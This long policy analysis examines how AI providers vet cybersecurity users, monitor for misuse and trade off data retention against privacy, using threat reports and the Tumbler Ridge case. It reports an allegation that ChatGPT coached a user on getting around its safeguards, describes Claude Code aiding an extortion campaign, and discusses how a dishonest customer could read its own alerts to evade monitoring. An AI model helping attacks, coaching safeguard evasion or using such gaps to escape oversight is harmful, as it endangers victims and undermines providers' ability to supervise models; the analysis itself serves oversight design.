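OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a known flaw in web software to show how access levels differ. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit and offered ways to detect the flaw instead. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but wouldn't run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in limited preview, ran the exploit against a test service. OpenAI says the preview was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable.

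In return, participants accept more scrutiny. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to allow data retention, except organisations it has exempted. OpenAI handles retention separately, and Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention. Applicants for Anthropic's two higher tiers must also attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outbound network connections. These measures might have helped in the Mythos case, but an attestation is only the customer's word that they are in place. Anthropic can enforce some of the other requirements directly. In its developer console, a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements on API keys, and if an organisation exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose access.

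An August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* makes the customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. The customer must report any suspected misuse immediately and cover OpenAI's liability to third parties if someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, and OpenAI may suspend access without a refund. These terms give customers a strong reason to monitor their own staff, whose activity they can see much better than OpenAI can. The terms also create a serious risk for small firms.

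Both companies also try to limit the intermediaries between themselves and the end user. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak customers extend their access to clients or build it into products, and directs those who want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic allows a security firm to serve clients after a further approval, if the firm's own staff operate the model and the clients receive only finished work. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but doesn't yet accept any product that lets customers write prompts. Anthropic needs to know much less about the clients under these limits, because they never use the model themselves.

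### Who gets left out

Critics object that these checks exclude capable people who lack the right documents or employer, and that they make everyone else hand over sensitive personal data. The forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* offers some evidence for the first complaint. In it, a security researcher described applying to OpenAI's programme as an individual. The identity check by Persona, an outside verification company, succeeded, but OpenAI still rejected the application, and its support staff said they could not escalate the case. Anthropic had verified the same person instantly.

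This is one user's report, but OpenAI's help pages make it believable. Support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted and apologised for a technical error in its verification process. After correcting the error, it removed access from the affected individual accounts and emailed their owners to ask them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

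Some people can't qualify however good their evidence is. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals need a paid plan as well as the physical key. Neither company accepts individual applications for its higher tiers. Anthropic may turn down an organisation because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, or because its government might compel it to share access. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they count against even careful defenders under such governments.

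The privacy complaint is harder to test. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described the exchange as a photo of a government ID in return for "reduced friction". A safety identifier lets a provider recognise a user without knowing their name, but an identity check requires someone to see the name and usually the face. If that record leaks, the engineer can't change her face as she would a password.

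OpenAI replies that objective checks widen access. It argues that it shouldn't decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that identity verification lets it approve "legitimate actors large and small" by clear criteria and, increasingly, automatically. Anthropic similarly says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it wants to reach as many defenders as it safely can. Its programme makes some provision for small applicants. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and a rejected applicant can try again after a week. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work.

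This answers the charge of favouritism well, since thousands of individuals could never have negotiated access one by one. It is a weaker answer for a researcher whose documents were accepted but whose application was rejected. Clear criteria don't help applicants who can't find out which one they failed, which is more likely when the process is automated and no person can review the result. The reply also doesn't address the privacy complaint, because the wider access depends on collecting the documents.

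The providers also don't claim that the checks are enough. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the company doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse and combines them with its other safeguards.

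## What the output is used for

A provider can check a security engineer's passport and her employer's registration and still not know what she does with an answer. It helps to separate four things. The request is the text that reaches the model. The purpose is what the sender means to do with the answer. The end use is what someone eventually does with the output, and the consequence is the result of that use.

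### The hospital and the extortionist

Suppose a manufacturer announces a flaw in the software that hospital staff use to log in from home. A hospital's security team pastes the announcement into a model and asks which versions are vulnerable, how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and how to tell from outside whether a server is exposed. The team uses the answers to decide which of its servers to repair first. An extortionist pastes in the same announcement and asks the same questions to decide which hospital to attack first.

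The end use can differ from the purpose. An engineer on the team might later sell the analysis, or the extortionist might decide it is safer to report the flaw for a reward. The consequence can differ from both. The team might crash a live server during a test and force the hospital to cancel a day's surgeries. The extortionist's attack might fail because the hospital installed the patch that morning. A provider that judged only by consequences would, in these cases, punish the engineers and ignore the extortionist.

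Several facts would distinguish the two, but the provider can see few of them:

| Fact | Can the provider see it? |
|---|---|
| Who employs the person | For the account holder, after an identity check |
| Whether the server's owner has agreed to a test | Only if someone sends proof |
| What the person asks next | Yes, if they ask the same provider |
| Which server they repair or attack | Only if the model does the work through tools |
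| Whether patient records leave the hospital | Only if the model handles the records |
| Whether anyone demands a ransom | Only if the model helps with the demand or someone reports it |

### Three gaps

In the hospital case, neither request reveals its purpose. OpenAI had the same difficulty with an operation it named Silver Lining Playbook. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to draft emails offering paid consulting work to US state officials and policy analysts. OpenAI acknowledged that the requests sometimes resembled ordinary recruitment. It suspected an intelligence approach partly because the users claimed to work for a Hong Kong company but wrote in the characters used on the mainland, and because they wanted to move recipients quickly from email to a video call. Even so, OpenAI claimed only "a possible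 intention for adversarial recruitment".

Providers also cannot directly observe what people do outside their systems. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI searched the web and found a hashtag from the report alongside memes that its models did not appear to have made. If the user had not returned to ChatGPT to edit the report, OpenAI might have concluded that the refusal had stopped the campaign.

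The output can also pass to someone else. In an operation linked to the Russian Rybar network, a user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One had over 150,000 views and another had 57. The accounts' follower counts probably explain most of that difference, and no one could have learned it from the prompt. OpenAI could not confirm how the texts had reached the accounts.

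The person who completes the end use may not know its purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian operation that invented journalists. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators used ChatGPT to refine articles and draft pitches to editors. About a dozen real outlets published nearly 100 of the articles under seven false names. In the hospital case, the security team might send its analysis to ten other hospitals to help them, and a single dishonest recipient could use it as a guide for an attack.

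### Evidence about end use

The easiest evidence to get is the user's own explanation. An extortionist can falsely claim to work for a hospital, and the operators of GTG-1002 told Claude a similar lie. Asking still helps, because a vetted customer who lies breaks the terms of access, and some users are surprisingly honest. In a romance scam that OpenAI calls Date Bait, at least one user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

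The rest of the conversation is usually more informative. Date Bait's operators had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, an estimate of how much the scammers could take in a final payment. An honest dating agency would have no reason to ask for that. But such documents are much better evidence of what operators intend than of what they achieve. CNA reported that the operators of a Russian campaign asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI could not corroborate everything in the operators' internal reports.

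A provider can use its contracts to require customers to report how they use the output. The hospital could list the servers it tested and attach written permission for each test. This requirement suits organisations that would suffer if they lost their accounts, but an extortionist would send a false report or none.

Tool calls are the best evidence a provider can get from its own systems, because an agent's actions can be part of the end use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) recounts that Claude helped to break into networks, analysed stolen financial data to set the ransoms, and generated the ransom notes shown on victims' screens. The ransom calculations distinguish this from authorised testing, since a hospital's testers might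 also break into its network but wouldn't work out how much it could afford to pay.

The early steps of that attack would have been harder to interpret. A tool call can reveal the address of the server an agent is scanning, but not whether the server's owner agreed to the scan. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users are now distinguished from low-risk ones by how they orchestrate an attack rather than by their technical skill. If so, a provider would learn more from the sequence of an agent's actions than from how advanced any one request looks.

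Victims and other companies have evidence that the provider lacks. A hospital that receives a ransom note knows the end use, but it probably doesn't know whether the attacker used a model, or whose. Social media companies can see which accounts post a text and where the accounts' administrators are. OpenAI began investigating No Bell, a Russian operation that targeted African readers, after a lead from Meta. OpenAI had the drafts, and Meta had the pages that published them.

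Police and intelligence agencies have powers that companies lack, such as seizing computers and following payments across several firms. Their leads may be the only way to connect an anonymous account to a crime. But these leads often arrive after the harm, and possibly after the provider has deleted its records. The agency also may not be free to explain what it knows. A provider that acts on an unexplained lead has to trust the agency's judgement, which is risky if a government wants to silence a critic.

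### Which cases outsiders confirmed

Most threat reports rely on the provider's own records, but OpenAI's report of February 2026 is unusually clear about what it could not verify:

| Operation | What OpenAI's records contained | Evidence from outside | What remained unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Witness, a scam that offered to recover victims' losses | Posts and forged documents for invented law firms | Public warnings from the FBI and a real law firm that the scammers impersonated | How much individual victims lost |
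| No Bell | Articles and posts about African politics | Meta's lead and its removal of the pages; articles on news sites | Who was behind it |
| Campaign against Takaichi | A plan and a status report | Matching hashtags and memes, which OpenAI found itself | Who posted them |
| Date Bait | Messages to targets and daily reports | General reporting on similar scams in Cambodia | The number of victims and the takings |
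| Silver Lining Playbook | Drafts of emails | A company website and LinkedIn profiles | Whether anyone sent the emails |

False Witness and No Bell are the only operations that another organisation specifically corroborated. The material about Takaichi is public, so others can check that it exists, but OpenAI inferred its link to the ChatGPT user.

Outside evidence can also show how small a part the model played. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says an investigation into AI-generated posts led to a fake think tank in Israel. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reported that the operators had used ChatGPT for the posts advertising the think tank, but not for its articles. OpenAI sampled 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of real academics' work. Judged only by OpenAI's own records,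 the operation would have looked like a fairly ordinary publicity campaign.

Anthropic's latest threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. This gives the recipients a chance to check Anthropic's conclusions, but doesn't show that they agree with them.

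### How export control checks end use

Governments faced this problem with weapons long before AI companies did, and "end use" is an established term in export control. Foreign governments that receive American arms agree to use them only for authorised purposes, pass them only to authorised recipients and keep them secure, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Similar risks arise in the hospital case, where the team could use its analysis against another hospital, give it to someone else, or leave it where a thief could find it.

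Since 1990, the State Department has run a programme of checks, called Blue Lantern, on weapons that American companies sell abroad directly. A company must apply for a licence. The department compares the names on the application with a watch list and chooses some transactions to check. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2023), staff at the US embassy then ask the foreign government or others to confirm who the buyer is, who will use the item, and for what. They can do this before the department grants the licence, before the goods leave, or after they arrive. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the department can refuse the licence, remove a party from it, update the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office.

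The latest figures, for the year to September 2025, come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, a law firm's summary of the department's annual report. The department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before. Its watch list had about 295,000 entries. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable. The commonest reasons were:

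- refusal to cooperate (55 cases);
- damaging information about the foreign party, or doubts about its reliability (29);
- failure to confirm that someone had ordered or received the goods (20);
- failure to confirm that the foreign party existed (9).

The department picks transactions that already look suspicious, and a company that refuses to answer may have done nothing wrong, so the 27% figure doesn't measure how often buyers misuse American weapons. GAO counted 4,361 checks between fiscal years 2013 and 2021. The department referred 85 of them, about 2%, to its compliance office as potential violations.

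Over the same nine years, the compliance office received 8,547 voluntary disclosures, in which exporters reported their own possible violations. These made up an average of 94% of the cases it opened. Exporters have reason to disclose because the department can reduce the penalty if they do and counts silence against them. This is the best evidence that reporting duties could work for AI customers, but it applies mainly to honest or cautious firms. The disclosures also often concern the exporter's own paperwork, such as shipping an item its licence didn't cover, rather than what the buyer did later.

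The checks also depend on the people who carry them out. The State Department's Office of Inspector General observed one check that didn't follow the guidance and partly blamed the lack of standard training. For arms that the US government supplies directly, the State Department relies mainly on the Defense Department to spot violations. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations as of February 2025.

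The comparison with AI fails in several ways. An official can check that a missile is still in its warehouse, but if the hospital's engineer copies the analysis and sends it to a friend, the original stays where it was and an inspection would find nothing missing. The licence process can hold up a shipment while an embassy makes enquiries, but a model answers in seconds. Blue Lantern covers a few hundred transactions a year, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. The US government can also approach other governments and prosecute offenders, who face up to 20 years in prison, while a provider can usually do no more than close an account or sue for breach of contract.

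Technical data, such as weapon designs, is a much closer parallel to a model's output. American law treats giving such data to a foreigner as a defence service. GAO found that the State Department couldn't readily say how many potential violations involved defence services, because of how it recorded cases. The department therefore couldn't easily show how well its system was working in the part of export control that most resembles AI.

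Even for weapons, the U.S. Code's *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services* requires only "reasonable assurance" and monitoring "to the extent practicable". That is a sensible standard for trusted-access programmes too. A provider could ask a few hundred vetted organisations, though not the general public, to show which systems they had tested and who gave permission, and could check a sample with the systems' owners.

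### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at a secondary school, and then committed suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account. In June 2025, an automated system flagged the user's descriptions of scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources for the debate, but OpenAI has confirmed the outline. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers had considered whether the user broke the rules and whether to tell the police.

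They decided that the user had broken the rules, and they closed the account. They didn't contact the police because, in O'Leary's words, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI told the police about the account only after the attack.

OpenAI then learned the attacker's name from public reports and discovered a second ChatGPT account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed. The company had lacked the visibility to connect the two accounts. When it made its decision in June, however, a classifier had found the conversations and people had reviewed them, so OpenAI had all the tracking it needed to consider a referral.

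O'Leary explained that the company had changed its criteria some months before the letter. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. Under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police. The conversations are the same, so the decision differs only because OpenAI changed how it interprets such conversations and how much risk it thinks justifies a call. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds that trigger an automated flag.

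The attack doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. Many people write about violence and never hurt anyone, and the reviewers had to judge the risk without knowing the outcome. They also couldn't see what the police knew. Officers had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, and someone who could combine that history with the conversations might have seen a greater danger than either OpenAI or the police saw alone. No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

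Later reporting has raised questions about whether ChatGPT helped the attacker. In September, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that an American journalist had obtained some of the conversations and found that the chatbot taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. The journalist's own account, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), quotes the chatbot as advising, "Just be clever about it." *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes an allegation that it also gave advice on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. Any conversations after the June ban couldn't have informed the reviewers' decision.

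These remain allegations. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported in October that the company was challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. Outsiders need the full, dated conversations to judge whether the reviewers misread what they saw.

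### The danger of reporting too much

OpenAI has defended a high threshold for calling the police. In its statement to CityNews for *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company argued that unannounced police visits to people's homes can be distressing and that reporting people raises privacy concerns. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so, since users may leave a service that reports them. But the worry is serious, because a novelist, a teenager with morbid interests or a patient describing intrusive thoughts could write things that alarm a stranger.

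An invented calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is planning an attack, d the chance that a police visit would prevent it, h the harm of an attack, and c the harm of a visit to someone who is planning nothing. A referral does more good than harm on average if:

p × d × h > (1 − p) × c

Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken visit, and a visit prevents one planned attack in ten. A referral is then worthwhile if p is above about 0.1%. At that threshold, police would visit about 1,000 people for each one who was planning an attack, and about 10,000 for each attack they prevented. If an attack is only 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken visit, the threshold rises to about 1%.

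Someone who accepts the first set of numbers will think the "credible and imminent" test is far too strict, because it excludes nearly everyone with a 1% chance of attacking. But the formula leaves out people who are never flagged. If users expect ChatGPT to report them, some will stop mentioning violent thoughts to it, including some it would have directed to a helpline. Police also have limited time, and if they receive thousands of weak referrals, they may respond more slowly to a strong one. Some mistaken visits also do more harm than others. An armed response to a person in a mental health crisis can end in death, so c depends heavily on whom the police send and what the provider tells them.

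## Monitoring without the provider keeping or reading the data

OpenAI's reviewers could debate whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account because the company had kept the user's conversations and let staff read them. Many banks, hospitals and law firms object to a provider keeping or reading their data. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system for such customers. The provider's software searches for misuse over time, but the text can be stored by the customer instead of the provider, and the provider's employees normally don't see it.

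### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request. Customers need the provider's approval to use ZDR, but it is available for capable models. For example, OpenAI offers it to eligible API customers for GPT-6 Astra.

Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. According to OpenAI's guide to API data, prompt caching can leave encrypted numbers that the model computed from a prompt on the processing machine for up to 24 hours. If a program requests an answer in the background, OpenAI stores the answer for about ten minutes so that the program can collect it. If the model calls another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to the data it receives. Features that depend on stored data, such as file uploads and fine-tuning, don't qualify for ZDR. Anthropic's version for Claude Code lets Anthropic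 keep data when it must to obey the law or combat misuse.

A law firm that asks a model to summarise a client's account of a dispute is sending out text it has a duty to keep confidential. Anthropic found that many of its regulated customers have strict rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Unlike the provider's staff, these customers' own staff have the training and clearance to read such text. If another company stores the data, the customer may also have to notify all its own customers and amend its contracts.

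Healthcare companies have similar worries. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), Zach Powers, the security chief of the healthcare company Abridge, says protecting sensitive data is fundamental to earning the trust of clinicians and patients. But confidentiality rules don't always forbid outside storage. Customers that have signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum can process patient data under some arrangements in which OpenAI keeps it. ZDR may be the easiest way for a hospital to meet its obligations, but not the only way.

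### What detection survives

A provider can still run safety classifiers on each request as it arrives, block the harmful ones and count an account's traffic. It can also keep the classifiers' results, as Anthropic does under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements to enforce its usage policy. Anthropic could therefore know that an account had triggered 40 flags in a week without having the requests that triggered them.

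In theory, a provider could also detect a slow attack from stored labels alone. It could use them to repeat the earlier calculation, in which 20 suspicious requests exposed a probable attacker. But if all 20 questions came from one university course, the labels wouldn't show it, and a reviewer would have no text to read. Labels also fail when requests are suspicious only in combination, because a classifier that judges each one alone would mark them all as harmless. And without the text, the provider couldn't run a better classifier over last month's traffic.

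Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. That leaves open how much of the original text it has to retain, and who should hold it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic decided in June 2026 that it needed the full text. On 9 June it began requiring 30-day retention for Mythos-class models, hoping to find attacks spread over many requests.

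People on Claude's consumer plans noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations with ZDR, which couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model under ZDR but didn't have to give up ZDR entirely. A bank could switch on retention in one workspace, use Fable there, and keep ZDR in its other workspaces with older models. If the bank used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stayed in Amazon's or Google's cloud.

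Anthropic predicted in a risk report that its data retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*, reported that the policy had angered some customers and deeply worried companies that handle large amounts of sensitive data. He linked to a *Wall Street Journal* article about a backlash against Anthropic in Silicon Valley.

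### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI offered an alternative on 19 August, when it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). The company was preparing for an expected stock-market listing and competing with Anthropic for business customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, so it had a commercial reason to offer one. But OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that detecting some risks requires context over time, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect.

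For a customer with ZDR, the system works roughly like this:

1. The customer sets up storage that it controls.
2. It sends a request. OpenAI's existing safety systems check that request on its own, as they already do under ZDR.
3. The prompt and the answer go into the customer's storage, and OpenAI keeps no copy after processing.
4. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
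5. If they find one, the customer gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only the alert's category and its severity.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records, and if it wants to appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant ones.

In August OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys.

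Under steps 5 and 6, a reviewer may have to decide what to do about an account without seeing the flagged conversation. Currently, an OpenAI reviewer can read the conversation before closing an account. Under PSP, the reviewer might learn only that a hospital's account triggered a severe cyber alert, which could mean that its security team was testing a server or that someone had stolen its key. OpenAI could ask the hospital, but it couldn't check the answer unless the hospital shared the conversation. The Indian Express pointed out in August that OpenAI had given little detail about how it would handle false positives.

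These will be common. If OpenAI closed accounts based on category and severity alone, and its flags were no more accurate than those in the earlier two-stage example, most of the accounts it closed would belong to innocent users.

### Private Retention and Safety Retention

Under a November 2026 version of its guide, OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from particular customers for particular models after telling them in writing. Two arrangements can replace it.

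Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. For its main text interface, it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. OpenAI excludes the logs from human review "unless required by applicable law", which suggests that staff could read the text if a law or a court compelled them to. The guide doesn't specify who holds the encryption keys, and refers customers to an appendix of the PSP white paper for the details.

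OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a customer when that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. The customer's other content is treated as before. This partly solves the problem of deciding on category and severity alone, because OpenAI can look more closely at an account it already suspects. But it has to warn the customer first, so a customer that is itself planning an attack would know when to stop.

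OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review under both Private Retention and ZDR. The exception is easy to defend, since a person should look at an image before the company accuses anyone. But if a children's hospital used the model to help document injuries, someone at OpenAI could review a patient's photograph that was flagged by mistake.

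### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. It had designed EFS with the three large cloud companies and more than 100 customers, including a group made up of the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

EFS has three parts, and a customer can switch on any of them separately:

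- Storage in the customer's own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google.
- Encryption keys that the customer manages.
- Fully automated review, with no Anthropic employee reading the text.

With all three on, Claude answers a request as usual, and a record of the activity goes to the customer's storage. Anthropic's automated systems then analyse a rolling window of these records for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked the customer's credentials. Any flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. Wells Fargo summarised the arrangement in a statement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

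Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and for each time software reads or moves the data. They also need people to read the flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security chiefs at regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Large banks already employ people to watch for misconduct by insiders, but a small medical practice doesn't and could end up ignoring its alerts.

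The length of the rolling window also limits how slow an attack the software can find. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify the length, but according to The Stack, customers can store the data "under their own retention policies". If that allowed a customer to delete everything after two days, EFS would miss most of the slow attacks that Anthropic gave as its reason for retention.

### Where things stood in November 2026

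Anthropic still keeps data from its strongest models for 30 days by default. On 9 November it added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list of models covered by this rule. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) described the September announcement as a retreat after pushback from enterprises. That is fair about the direction of the change but overstates how complete it was.

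While they wait for EFS, eligible organisations can use all three Fable models with ZDR for internal applications. Some products built on Claude can offer their business customers the same option. This arrangement doesn't cover Mythos, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. Real-time classifiers still check every request.

This temporary arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasons for the June rule. The company had argued that effective detection requires stored data, but then let some customers use the same class of model without data storage. It may have judged, plausibly, that established companies with internal applications were less dangerous than the average customer. But stolen credentials are one of the threats Anthropic named, and thieves have good reason to want a large company's key. Anthropic evidently considered the extra risk tolerable for a few months.

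*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September and that Anthropic had opened a beta version of EFS to business customers by 28 November.

| | Anthropic's 30-day default | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | Anthropic: EFS with all three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The customer | The customer |
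| Who holds the keys | Usually the company that stores it; eligible customers can manage their own | The customer | The customer |
| What software reads it | Anthropic's safety systems | OpenAI's safety systems | Anthropic's safety systems |
| What the provider's staff learn | The text, if a reviewer opens a flagged conversation | The alert's category and severity | Not the text; the announcement doesn't mention category or severity |
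| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, although OpenAI decides whether to act | The customer |
| How an appeal works | Anthropic can check the conversation itself | The customer can choose to share records | The announcement doesn't describe one |

When OpenAI previewed PSP, Gogia said the companies differed over evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the provider to keep the alert. EFS moved Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position.

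### Does Anthropic also receive the flag?

Anthropic's announcement says that flags "go directly to the customer" and that the customer's people "take it from there", but it doesn't say whether Anthropic gets a copy or a summary. Help Net Security reports that the signal goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, but Anthropic could still receive a copy that only software processes.

There are reasons to suspect that Anthropic receives something. It keeps classifier results under its ordinary ZDR agreements, and it would be odd for it to learn less from a system it built to improve detection. It also reserves the right to change or withdraw its temporary ZDR offer in response to misuse, which would require knowing about it. But that offer isn't EFS, and its real-time classifiers could supply the information. The announcement doesn't rule out a design in which only the customer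 learns about a slow attack.

If Anthropic gets no flag, EFS is mainly a security service for Anthropic's customers. It would help a bank discover that someone had stolen its key, but would do little to enforce Anthropic's rules against the bank, since Anthropic couldn't close an account over a pattern it didn't know about.

### When the customer is the attacker

Both designs should work well if a bank employee uses the bank's account to prepare an attack on another company. The bank gets an alert, reads the employee's conversations and knows far more about the employee than OpenAI or Anthropic does. It also has a strong reason to stop the attack, because the victim might sue the bank.

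Now suppose the employee is the security analyst who reads the bank's alerts. Under EFS, the analyst would see the flag on their own work and could dismiss it. The bank can reduce this risk by sending each alert to two people, or to a department that doesn't use the model. Under PSP, OpenAI also learns that something happened, so it could contact someone else at the bank or suspend the account if a severe alert went unanswered.

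Misuse is much harder to detect if the whole organisation is dishonest, such as a front company that passed the provider's checks. It would read its own alerts, learn which requests looked suspicious and adjust them. It could also tell OpenAI that every alert concerned authorised testing, which is the same answer a legitimate testing firm would give.

An invented calculation shows how much a customer's answer is worth. In the two-stage example, about 86 of the remaining flags were correct and about 100 were false. Suppose 90% of the correct flags concern thieves or dishonest employees, and their organisations confirm the misuse. The other 10%, about nine flags, come from dishonest organisations that deny it. Honest organisations truthfully deny the 100 false flags. The provider then receives about 109 denials:

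9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

A flag has a 46% chance of being correct before the customer responds. If the customer denies it, the chance falls to 8%, so asking customers is useful. But a provider that accepts every denial will never act against a dishonest organisation. If it closes the account after every denial, it punishes about 11 honest customers for each dishonest one, assuming one flag per customer.

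To do better, the provider needs evidence that a dishonest customer can't easily fake. This is difficult when the customer controls the storage, because the customer might delete or edit records before sharing them. The provider could keep a hash of each record, which is a short code computed from the record's contents. The hash wouldn't reveal the conversation, but it would no longer match if the customer changed a word. The provider could also suspend a customer whose records went missing or whose keys stopped working. Neither company's announcement describes such checks. A matching hash would show that a record hadn't been changed, but the record could still contain a lie about having permission to test a server.

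A group could also spread its requests over several customer accounts, as the resellers of Claude did. If each customer's records stay in its own storage, the software has to compare records from different organisations to find the group. Both companies want to detect such groups, but a bank might object if software combined its records with a competitor's, even if no person saw the result. Neither announcement makes clear whether the software compares records across customers.

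Approval rules make all these cases rarer, because only eligible organisations get ZDR or EFS. A spy agency's front company would have to pass for one of them. Under OpenAI's guide, ZDR customers are also responsible for their users' compliance with OpenAI's rules. Honest customers therefore have a reason to investigate suspected misuse, and OpenAI has grounds to act against dishonest ones if it can find them.

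### What a customer's keys control

If customers hold the encryption keys and the provider's employees have no copy, those employees can't read the data. The monitoring software still has to decrypt the text to look for patterns in it.

OpenAI's existing key-management service, which protects data saved by other features, shows how this works. A customer creates a key in its own cloud account and can restrict it in any way that still lets OpenAI use it to encrypt and decrypt. The customer can log every use of the key and withdraw OpenAI's access to it, but can't tell from the log whether OpenAI used the decrypted text for monitoring or for something else.

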